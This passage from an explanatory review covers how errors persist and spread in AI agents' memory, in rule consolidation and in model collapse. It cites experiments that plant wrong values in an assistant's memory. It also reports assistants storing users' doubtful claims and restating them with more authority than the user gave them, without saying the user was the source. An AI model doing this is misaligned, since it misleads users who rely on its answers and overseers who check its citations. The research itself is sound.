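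$$A^{r-1} \to M^r \to A^r \qquad\text{and}\qquad A^{r-1} \to Q^r \to A^r$$

On the first route, the system writes the wrong answer into memory and the model later reads it. On the second, the user relies on the wrong answer in the next message. For example, a customer who is told that her refund period has expired might ask about repairs instead of giving the delivery date. The graph also has an arrow from each memory to the next, so an old error can persist without anyone repeating it.

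To measure the two routes, Xiao and colleagues wrote a correct and a wrong version of the same answer, with the wording otherwise as similar as possible. They gave one version to the program that updates the memory and one to a simulated user. This produced four versions of each conversation, which then continued independently:

| | User sees the correct answer | User sees the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
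| **Memory receives the correct answer** | $cc$: no error | $ce$: error through the question only |
| **Memory receives the wrong answer** | $ec$: error through memory only | $ee$: error through both |

$Y(k)$ is 1 if the error is present $k$ turns later and 0 otherwise. The effect of the memory route is the average of $Y_{ec}(k) - Y_{cc}(k)$, the effect of the question route is the average of $Y_{ce}(k) - Y_{cc}(k)$, and the total effect is the average of $Y_{ee}(k) - Y_{cc}(k)$. Subtracting $Y_{cc}(k)$, the value for the error-free conversation, removes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

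The researchers built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, about facts such as a user's plans, preferences and routines. They introduced one error at turn 3 and followed it for the remaining 12 turns, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B. They kept only the runs in which the wrong answer put the error into memory and the correct answer left the memory clean. This left 125 runs for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The results therefore show what happens once an error is in memory, but don't measure how often errors get there.

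In the first turn after the error, the total effect on ordinary answers was 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. Twelve turns later it had fallen to 4 and 7 points. But the error often persisted after it stopped appearing in the conversation. Xiao and colleagues also asked the model directly about the affected fact at every turn, and these questions brought out the error more often and for longer, with a first-turn effect of 94 points for Qwen and 77 for OLMo. An error can thus disappear because the conversation has moved on, and return when somebody asks about the subject again. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that monitoring an agent's answers often fails to reveal that its memory is misleading it.

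The memory route affected the memory's contents and the model's answers to direct questions more than the question route did. Combining the two routes usually had no more effect than the sum of their separate effects, and often less, presumably because an answer that is already wrong can't be made wrong again.

### A memory that is rewritten and a memory that is not

In these experiments, a language model rewrote the memory after every turn, combining the latest exchange with what was already there. Xiao and colleagues compared this with a store that keeps every exchange as a separate entry and retrieves the three that share the most words with the new question. The error gradually disappeared from the rewritten memory but remained in the store of separate entries, because no later step changed or removed the entry containing it.

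This comparison measured only whether the error was in memory. A separate entry can stay in memory for months without being relevant to any request, so the result doesn't show that separate entries cause more wrong answers.

Rewriting a memory does not reliably remove its errors either. *KEEPER* (2026) gives an example from an agent in a simulated house. The agent could observe that it was in the kitchen and that a metal pot was empty, but its memory listed its location as the bathroom and the pot as containing an unknown substance. The next rewrite corrected the room but kept the mistake about the pot. In later rewrites the room became wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen. The claim about the pot remained through several more updates, became ambiguous, and then disappeared without being corrected.

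Repeated rewriting can erode true statements in memory as well as false ones. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked stored memories and found that the rewrites increasingly changed when an event was supposed to happen and whether it was planned, uncertain or real. One memory of a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it.

### Repairing the memory or the conversation

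Xiao and colleagues then tested what it takes to remove the error. Just before the third turn after the mistake, they replaced the affected conversation, the affected memory or both with the versions from the error-free run. They did this for Qwen with the rewritten memory, and measured the remaining effect with direct questions:

| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
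| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Repairing the memory removed more than twice as much of the effect as repairing the conversation. The two reductions add up to almost exactly the reduction from doing both, so each repair seems to have removed a different part of the effect.

These figures are best cases because the researchers had a clean copy of the memory from running the same conversation without the error. A company that discovers a mistake in a live system has no such copy and has to work out which entries the mistake affected.

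### Wrong entries look like evidence

Checking an answer against the source it cites may not reveal an error, because the source itself may be wrong. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images over many sessions. In 133 tests, they changed a record to give a plausible but wrong value, such as a different number. They then let the assistant process the rest of the conversation, including any later merging of records, and asked a question that depended on the value. For comparison, they repeated each test with a harmless change, usually reversing the order of the sentences in the record.

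At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The assistant retrieved an affected record in every test and gave a wrong answer in 45% of them, compared with 2% after the harmless change. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the affected record as its evidence. A reviewer who checked such an answer against the quoted record would find that they matched.

When the altered record was the only source for the fact, 71% of the answers were wrong, compared with 3% after the harmless change. When other records or images also contained the fact, 12% were wrong, compared with 2% after the harmless change. However, Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, so the other records were generally right, whereas in a correction loop they may be copies of the same mistake.

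The assistant was also bad at finding these errors. When Jiang and colleagues had it look for faults in its own memory, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with an altered value. When they told it that its answer was wrong, it usually attributed the mistake to the answering step, since the record seemed to support the answer. They acknowledge that no check against the memory will find a wrong value that is the same in every record and every earlier version.

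In another 130 tests, the researchers removed the needed fact instead of changing it, and only 28% of the answers were wrong. The model often found the fact in another record. A later merge could also restore the removed facts, but 65% of them were still missing at the end.

### Why some errors fade and others accumulate

Xiao and colleagues introduced each error once, and the conversations then moved on to other topics. The model wrote its later answers into memory, but fewer and fewer of them repeated the error. EHRAgent and AgentDriver, by contrast, kept getting tasks similar to earlier ones, and when they stored everything, each wrong output became another example in memory.

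Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, isolated the effect of storing an answer again after using it. For each of 190 questions they put an unsuitable old answer into memory. In one version they left it alone, in a second the system retrieved it six times, and in a third the system also wrote a new record based on it after each retrieval. They then added the same verified correction to all three and asked the question. The ranges cover four different memory systems:

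| What happened to the old answer | Its weight in the search results before the correction | Old answer given after the correction | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Retrieved six times | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Retrieved and stored again six times | 0.93 | 19.5–23.2% | 64.2–68.4% |

The weight runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the top results come from the old answer and closely resemble it. Retrieving the old answer made a difference only when it was stored again, because the copies took up places in the search results that the correction would otherwise have had. The copies all came from one source, but they appeared in the model's input as several records that agreed.

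The copies kept their influence over time. Li and colleagues ran 30 more queries after the correction without storing anything new, and in three of the four systems the old answer's weight barely changed, going from 0.660 to 0.654. In the fourth, the weight was slightly higher and just as steady. But the experiment forced the system to write a copy after every retrieval, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

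A rough calculation shows when a wrong entry will multiply. Suppose that $r$ later requests retrieve the entry before it expires or newer entries displace it. Each time, the agent follows it with probability $f$, and the system stores the resulting wrong decision with probability $a$. On average, one wrong entry then gives rise to

$$R = r f a$$

new ones. If $R$ is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of $1/(1-R)$ wrong entries, counting the first. If $R$ is above 1, the number tends to grow.

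Suppose four later requests retrieve the lamp refusal and the agent follows it 45% of the time, the rate at which wrong values led to wrong answers in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The shop's reviewer reads one decision in five and misses a quarter of the errors in those decisions. If the shop stores only reviewed decisions, a wrong decision has a 5% chance of entering memory. Then $R = 4 \times 0.45 \times 0.05 = 0.09$, and the lamp refusal leads to almost no further wrong entries. If the shop also stores the 80% of decisions that nobody reads, the chance rises to 85% and $R$ to 1.53. The fifth generation would then contain about eight wrong entries.

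This calculation assumes that entries don't affect each other. In practice, the kettle correction may appear in the same prompt, and several copies of the lamp refusal may compete for the same few places. But the calculation still shows why the same wrong entry can be harmless in one system and spread in another. A strict filter lowers $a$, an expiry date lowers $r$, and correct records of the same fact lower $f$.

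### What a correction in the conversation leaves in the store

When a user corrects an assistant, the next answer may be right because the correction is still in the conversation, even if nothing in memory has changed. In the repair experiment, restoring the conversation but not the memory left almost three quarters of the error's effect in place.

Many systems save a correction as a new entry but keep the old one. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the old answer and its copies stayed in the store and competed with the correction. The researchers got better results by admitting only one record from each original source and excluding records that a verified correction had replaced. Together with a final check of the answer, this raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0%. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the same method lowered accuracy from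 37.8% to 21.2%, because it withheld old records and had no reliable ones to replace them.

Consumer products also keep information in several places. According to OpenAI's help page, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it. To remove the information completely, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, and check the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

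Deleting a wrong entry does not give the model the right answer. *Memory Is a Derivation* tested three models on questions that depended on one stored fact. Distorting the memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with a correct memory, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points. A missing memory may still be safer if the model then responds "I don't know."

A correction can also fail because the memory no longer holds the information needed to apply it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested memories that had kept a wrong result but not its source. When a correction included only the fact that there was a mistake, the model never recovered the right value, and either repeated the wrong result or declined to answer. The refund shop would have this problem if it stored only "refund refused" without the delivery date.

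Finally, a deleted error can come back through the decisions it influenced, which may still be in the store. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that an agent that summarizes the records of tasks it did under a mistaken rule may derive the same rule again.

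## What happens when corrections are rewritten as general rules?

In many agents, a language model periodically replaces the stored corrections with a shorter set of general rules or summaries, a step known as consolidation. The refund shop might replace the kettle case and forty similar ones with a single line about how to count the 30 days. That line takes up less of the prompt and covers products that nobody has complained about yet. But it may leave out the circumstances that made the original correction right, so a memory built entirely from good corrections can still contain a bad rule.

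### Why not just keep the cases?

Raw records accumulate, and many repeat one another. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its agent products. After each task, the agent's own model writes one to three short lessons. If it learns from five tasks that an app returns results in pages, the store gains five versions of the same lesson. A later search may then return all five and leave no room for anything else. Merging near-duplicates reduced 290 lessons to 191 rules. With all 191 in its prompt, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, compared with 79.8% without memory.

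Long records also leave less room for the current task. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tested an agent that summarizes its older context, then switched the summaries off and cut the oldest text whenever space ran out. Accuracy on a test of software tool use fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. On simulated household tasks the agent still nearly always succeeded, but the text it carried into each new task grew from 19,700 tokens (word fragments) to 50,700.

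A rule can also help with requests for which a search wouldn't retrieve the original case. A search for entries resembling a complaint about a torn sofa would probably miss the kettle case, but a rule about delivery dates applies to both. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report experiments that mostly count against consolidation, but they still expect agents to need it eventually. They argue that raw histories grow without limit and are hard to recombine for new tasks.

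How far to compress corrections into rules is a separate choice. When Jayaram and colleagues first asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, the model produced twelve that read well but raised the completion rate by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for a fuller set of 191. Of those 191 rules, 144 came from a single lesson each, and summarizers tend to drop details that occur only once. However, the weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with fewer rules, completing 55.4% of tasks with about 29 selected rules and 51.2% with all 199 of its own.

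### How a true correction becomes a false rule

Suppose the refund shop also makes engraved watches, and customers can cancel those orders within 14 days of ordering. The model that maintains the rules starts from the kettle correction and rewrites it each time new cases come in:

| Version of the rule | A wrong decision it can cause |
|---|---|
| For damaged goods, count the 30 days from delivery. | None |
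| Count deadlines from delivery. | Accepting the cancellation of a watch 25 days after the order, because it arrived on day 20 |
| Grant refunds when an order arrived late. | Refunding an undamaged lamp that the customer no longer wants |

Every correction behind these rules was right. The second version omits the words "damaged goods", and the third omits both those words and the deadline. Both versions are shorter than the original and read like sensible advice, so a person skimming the list might not notice what is missing.

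Zhang and colleagues tracked a real rule that declined in the same way. It was used by an agent that did simulated household tasks with ExpeL, a method that gives each rule votes. The rule began as specific advice for tasks that ask the agent to examine one object with another, such as a lamp. After 80 rounds of rewriting, it had become advice to choose the simplest action that advances the current goal. After 200, it was only advice to do what advances the goal, which the agent would do anyway. Meanwhile, its votes rose from 28 to 99, because ExpeL counts an edit as a vote and keeps the total when the text changes.

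A rule drawn from many cases can also be wrong. Under one well-supported rule in the IBM system, the agent kept requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5. It received five items, concluded it had reached the last page and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues fixed the rule by hand, so the agent now sets the limit itself and continues until a page is empty. They point out that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct, and they would not run such a loop unattended without some signal of correctness.

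One remedy is to store each correction with the condition under which it applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18, which an agent wrongly writes as "age > 18". The system tests the corrected query, then saves the correction with the requirement that the boundary value be included. If a user later requests people strictly over 18, the system should therefore keep "age > 18".

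### Correct solutions, worse performance

A rule might go wrong because the cases behind it contained mistakes. To exclude this cause, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write general strategies from correct solutions only. They used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles again with the strategies in the prompt.

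When GPT-5.4 wrote its strategies from all the solutions in one pass, it solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it updated the strategies after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model processed them.

The gap narrowed when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, to 70.0% for solutions processed together and 55.8% for solutions processed one at a time. They also extended the test to 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least half the time:

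| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Strategies after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Strategies after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The average of 58.5% shows that the model didn't reliably solve a puzzle again after solving it once, so the starting score of 100% on the 19 puzzles overstates the harm the strategies did. The top row of the table also has an advantage, because the researchers chose the puzzles by how often the model solved them without memory. But this can't explain the drop of almost 17 points between the first round and the tenth. Good corrections alone therefore don't prevent the failure, and a refund reviewer who never made a mistake could still end up with an agent that applied the wrong rule.

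Perhaps a more capable agent would notice the problem and stop rewriting. Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, which could inspect, revise and delete its memory as it saw fit. They ran it with four models on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score reached | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
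| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 lost everything it had gained, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept less than half of its gain. Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's initial improvement was a single puzzle. Measuring from the best of several scores also makes any later score look like a decline, but chance alone would rarely produce drops as large as the 22-point ones for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

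Prompt length does not explain the result, because padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, changed accuracy by less than four points. The problem also appeared in all seven published memory systems the researchers tested, although not in every setting. LangMem, for example, showed no decline on simulated online shopping with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow examples

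To write a good rule, a model first has to work out which cases belong together. The puzzles came in six types, and when GPT-5.4 had to write strategies after every eight examples, it often combined cases of different types. It could tell the types apart. When it was allowed to keep the solutions unchanged, it eventually built a store that covered all six, though this took 568 examples. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it merged damage claims with watch cancellations because both depend on a date.

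The most extreme merger happened in the household tasks, where a small model, GPT-5-nano, maintained the rules. In one update it combined 50 rules into a single ten-step procedure. An agent running Qwen3.5-27B completed 37 of 48 test tasks with the 50 rules, 24 with the merged procedure, and 19 without memory.

Even a correct group of cases can produce a rule that omits the conditions under which it applies and so interferes with other kinds of task. In another household experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 21 of the 38 surviving rules began with an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp. This helps only when the task is to look at something under the lamp, as it was in 8 of the 48 tests. These near-copies had displaced useful advice, for example that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

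Rules can also become too narrow. When the researchers gave the model puzzles of only one type, its strategies kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. If all of one month's corrections concerned kettles, the shop might get a rule about kitchen appliances and keep miscounting the days for lamps.

To find out which part of the update did the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could see and do as it processed 400 solutions one at a time, then measured its accuracy on new puzzles:

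| What the model may do to its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, with no rules | 76.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory, so letting it rewrite its memory entries barely helped. Forbidding edits but allowing deletions raised accuracy by about 21 points. When the model could only add entries, hiding the old ones raised accuracy by 20 points, presumably because it could no longer build on its earlier mistakes. This second gain appeared only when the model updated its memory after every puzzle. When it updated after every eight, hiding the old entries lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points, and the memory filled with so many duplicates that it no longer fit in the prompt.

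A rough calculation shows why the number of rewrites matters so much. Suppose each rewrite keeps a particular condition with probability 0.98, and a lost condition never comes back. After $n$ rewrites the condition survives with probability

$$0.98^{\,n}$$

The refund reviewer corrects 21 decisions a week. If the shop rewrites its rules after each correction, the words "damaged goods" have a 65% chance of surviving the first week and an 18% chance of surviving four. If it rewrites the rules once a week, the chance of surviving four weeks is 92%. In practice, a later case may restore the condition, but only if it involves that distinction.

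This also helps reconcile the puzzle results with IBM's. Jayaram and colleagues built their rules from a fixed set of past tasks, merged two lessons only if following one was equivalent to following the other, and copied over unchanged any lesson the model had failed to cover. Their 9.5-point gain shows that cautious consolidation can help, but they did not test hundreds of successive updates.

In the more realistic tests, Zhang and colleagues also found that putting summarized records of past tasks straight into the prompt usually worked as well as or better than using rules written from the same tasks. Exceptions included Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, which reached 74% with one rule-writing method and at most 70% with records. An automatic search for better prompt instructions raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The instructions it found told the model to treat any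 stored strategy as a tentative hint.

### How a deleted rule can come back

In the puzzle experiments, the rules became wrong even though the solutions they were drawn from were still correct. In a working system, the agent acts on its rules and then stores what it did, so a bad rule can also corrupt the records that later rules are drawn from. Wang and colleagues call this cycle "error reproduction". Suppose the shop's rules include "count the 30 days from the order date". The agent refuses ten late deliveries because of this rule, and the system stores the refusals. At the next consolidation, a model searches the records for patterns and finds that the agent always counts from the order date. It writes the same rule again, even if it has never seen the original.

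This differs from an agent simply copying a stored output, because the error returns in a new rule with no obvious link to the old one. Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the records used to write a new rule include some that the agent produced with a bad rule in its prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the new rule is then also bad, and $\eta$ the probability that the system stores it. The probability that all three things happen in one round is

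$$q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

With $q = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$, for example, it is 24%. Excluding the affected records reduces $q$ to zero, and rejecting every bad rule reduces $\eta$ to zero. Deleting the original rule does neither, because the ten refusals and any rules the model has already derived from them stay in the store. To remove the error, the shop would also have to trace and deal with those records and rules. That requires knowing which rules were in the prompt for each decision, and consolidation can destroy that information. An early version of IBM's system silently dropped the number of lessons behind each merged rule, along with a label that another team relied on.

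The evidence that errors reproduce in practice is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules derived from records with a flagged rule in the prompt were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But some rules may come up more on harder tasks, and rules derived from those tasks would be flagged too. A much more direct test would be to plant a bad rule, delete it and check whether it returns, which the researchers did not do.

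Errors can also pass from one version of a memory to the next without the agent acting on them. *KEEPER*, the source of the example in which an agent's memory wrongly described an empty pot, calls this self-consistency bias. Because each version of a memory is partly a copy of the one before, agreement between successive versions is weak evidence that either is true. The researchers chose the pot example after the fact from one run of a small model, so it shows that such errors can persist despite contrary evidence, but not how often. Training the model to react less to changes in its old memory raised its success on new household tasks from 92.5% to 94.8%, but the researchers didn't measure whether the memory became more accurate.

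### Keep the records and throw away the advice

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative they call Anti-Persistence. The agent permanently stores what it did in each task and whether it succeeded. When a new task arrives, it retrieves similar records and may write advice from them, which it deletes after the task. The advice can describe actions that worked, set out a broader plan or warn against past mistakes. The agent can also use the records directly. It chooses among these options according to how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for writing advice.

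In the refund shop, the agent would look up the kettle case and similar ones each time a late delivery came in, and work out again how to count the days. Bad advice would then directly affect one decision instead of every later one. The researchers acknowledge that it could still influence the next piece of advice through the record of that decision.

They tested the method with three models on household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, using new tasks after ten rounds of practice. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. Averaged over all nine, it succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only records, 49.0% for one that stored only rules and 49.3% for one that stored both. The other two combinations both used the model Gemma-4-31B. On household tasks, the method scored 97.3%, compared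 with 98.0% for Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes itself notes about its failures. On science experiments, it scored 54.1%, compared with 56.3% for the agent that stored both records and rules. These two differences are within the variation between runs, as is the method's one-point lead on online shopping with Llama-4-Scout.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of storage more directly by having the agent write advice in the same way, then either keeping or discarding it. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent succeeded on 26.7% of household tasks when the advice was kept and 54.7% when it was discarded. Discarding also helped in the other three comparisons, by 3.3 to 12.3 points. This shows that stored advice can do harm, but not that the harm came from rules reproducing themselves.

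Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on online shopping. But adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Discarding everything also prevents the agent from reusing reliable rules. The refund shop already has a correct written policy, which no one should have to infer from old cases.

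### When the user's correction is wrong or too broad

The refund reviewer is an employee who can look up the policy, but a personal assistant takes its corrections from its user, who may be mistaken, may later change their mind, or may intend the correction for one occasion only. The assistant then has to decide what to write down.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users assert something doubtful. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user who advises clients on decluttering insists that every item should be cataloged and kept, never thrown away. The assistant saves this as the user's preferred method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the assistant recommends it anyway.

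Across 16 models and two assistant programs, later answers relied on a user's doubtful claim in 68.1% of runs in which the assistant had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. Assistants probably save the most convincing claims, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant also rewrote the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by stating an opinion as fact, and in 25.0% it left out that the user was the source.

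Newer models did much better overall. In the latest generation of four model families, later answers relied on the claim in 16.8% of runs without a saved note and 40.8% with one. Saving the claim made failure 2.4 times as likely, up from 1.6 times in the previous generation. Mao and colleagues tested ways to undo the effect in one of the newer models. Asking the assistant to correct or delete its note worked better than retracting the claim in conversation, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified worked better still.

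Outdated corrections can linger in subtler ways. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who was once interested in Pacific Islands music and now asks about Indian classical music. The assistant recognizes the new interest and recommends suitable material, but still connects its answer to the old interest. The answer looks mostly right, so the user may not think to correct it.

Better models may be more likely to apply a preference too widely. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models ignore a stored preference when it is inappropriate in messages to other people. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them most often. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) likewise reports that more capable models tend to overuse preferences, possibly because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt.

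Several systems try to record how far a correction extends. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a coding agent that stores each rule with its scope, its exceptions and the feedback behind it, and makes a change only when the user's own words support it. If a user who prefers short answers writes "be detailed this time", the stored preference does not change. *MindMemOS* (2026) keeps corrections that matter only for the current task out of long-term memory. *Decision Context* (2026) adds that an agent needs to stay silent by default when nothing has to change, because applying a rule to the wrong case can be worse than having no memory.

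But an agent may ignore a condition even when it is in the prompt. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied arrangements that a user accepts only for certain situations. For instance, a user might agree that the assistant can decline sales pitches without asking, but only from companies she has never dealt with. The assistant passed a test if it acted when the condition held and asked first when it didn't. The best combination of model and memory system passed 38% of the tests. When the prompt contained the entire conversation, including the user's exact words, the four models passed between 5% and 43%.

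## What happens when a model retrains on outputs nobody has checked?

Suppose the refund shop fine-tunes its agent instead of giving it stored rules, and trains only on the 800 decisions a week that nobody reads. Every label then comes from the model itself, which is the case $s = 1$ in the scratched-goods equation. A model without bias would stay the same in that equation, but in practice it gets worse because each version learns from a limited sample of the previous version's outputs. A verifier is useful only to the extent that the loop does better with it than with no checking.

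### How variety disappears

Suppose that fair refunds for scratched goods average \$20 with a standard deviation of \$5, since some scratches are worse than others. A simple model learns this distribution and produces $n = 100$ new amounts, and the next model trains on those alone. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too low on average:

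$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\hat\sigma^2_t = 0.99\,\hat\sigma^2_t$$

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its original value. A variance that low corresponds to a standard deviation of about \$3. If the mean is still \$20, the share of refunds above \$30 has fallen from one in 44 to about one in 2,100.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias from the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant, but the variety still disappears. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink a number. For example, a factor of 0.8 followed by one of 1.2 leaves 0.96. The variance shrinks in most runs but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that the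 logarithm of the variance falls by about $1/n$ per round, so with $n = 100$, a typical run keeps just over a third of its variance after 100 rounds. With the uncorrected formula, the bias shrinks the variance further, and a typical run keeps about 13%.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance converges to zero with probability 1 even with the corrected formula. The paper calls this kind of degradation "model collapse". Early on, the model loses rare cases, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The mean also drifts away from \$20. With 100 samples per round, it is typically off by \$5, or one standard deviation, after 100 rounds.

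Whole categories of output can disappear. Suppose one decision in 1,000 offers the customer a replacement part. A sample of 800 decisions has a 45% chance of containing no such offer, and a model that exactly matched a sample with none would never offer a replacement part again. Shumailov and colleagues show that this cycle of sampling and retraining can stop only when every output is the same, for example when the model refuses everything.

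Sampling error alone degrades a model slowly, though. With 10,000 samples per round instead of 100, the same loss of variance takes about 10,000 rounds. In experiments, neural networks degrade much faster than that, so other errors must contribute.

### Experiments with text and images

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each 64-token passage of the training text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles, where lower perplexity means better prediction. Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When the later models were trained without any original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models got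 only slightly worse.

Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some text that the first model would never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Discouraging repetition didn't help, and perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original setup.

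*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports results from similar loops with image generators. When each model trained only on its predecessor's pictures of faces, a faint cross-hatched pattern became stronger with every generation. Handwritten digits generated in another loop were illegible by the tenth generation.

In practice, people usually keep the better-looking pictures or set the model to favor typical ones, rather than keeping a random sample. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this preference by a number $\lambda$, where 1 means no preference and lower values mean more typical outputs. With $\lambda$ below 1, the digits stayed legible but became nearly identical. In the refund example, each round multiplies the variance by $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.9$ reduces the expected variance to 35% of its original value in ten rounds,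 about as much as sampling error does in a hundred. A manager who looked at individual outputs would not notice this loss of variety, because each one would look fine.

### Keeping the old data

In most of these experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size for its successor. The results for a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters show how much the choice matters. The figures are prediction loss on unseen TinyStories text, so lower is better:

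| Training data from round 2 on | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories so far, including the originals | 1.82 | 1.74 | |
| Only the latest model's stories | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Only the latest model's stories, but more of them each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | |
| Only the latest model's stories, written at low temperature | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its likeliest words. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 made replacement far more damaging but hardly affected accumulation, where the loss was 1.75 in round 4. The third row shows that a larger dataset isn't enough without the originals. The larger dataset probably still helped the accumulating models, which trained for more steps each round. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "original" here means only that the stories came from outside the loop.

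The scratched-goods example shows why accumulation works. Let $\hat\mu_t$ be the average refund that the model has learned after $t$ rounds. The next batch averages $\hat\mu_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is sampling error. If the new batch replaces the old data, the whole error enters the model. If the shop keeps all batches, the new one is only $1/t$ of the data:

$$\text{replace: } \hat\mu_t = \hat\mu_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \hat\mu_t = \hat\mu_{t-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{t}$$

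Independent errors add up by their squares. With replacement, the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is $t$ times that of the first model. With accumulation, it is larger by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645$$

With 100 refunds per batch, the first model's estimate is typically off by 50 cents. After 100 rounds of replacement, the typical error is \$5. With accumulation, that error never exceeds 65 cents, even though the original data eventually become a negligible share of the total.

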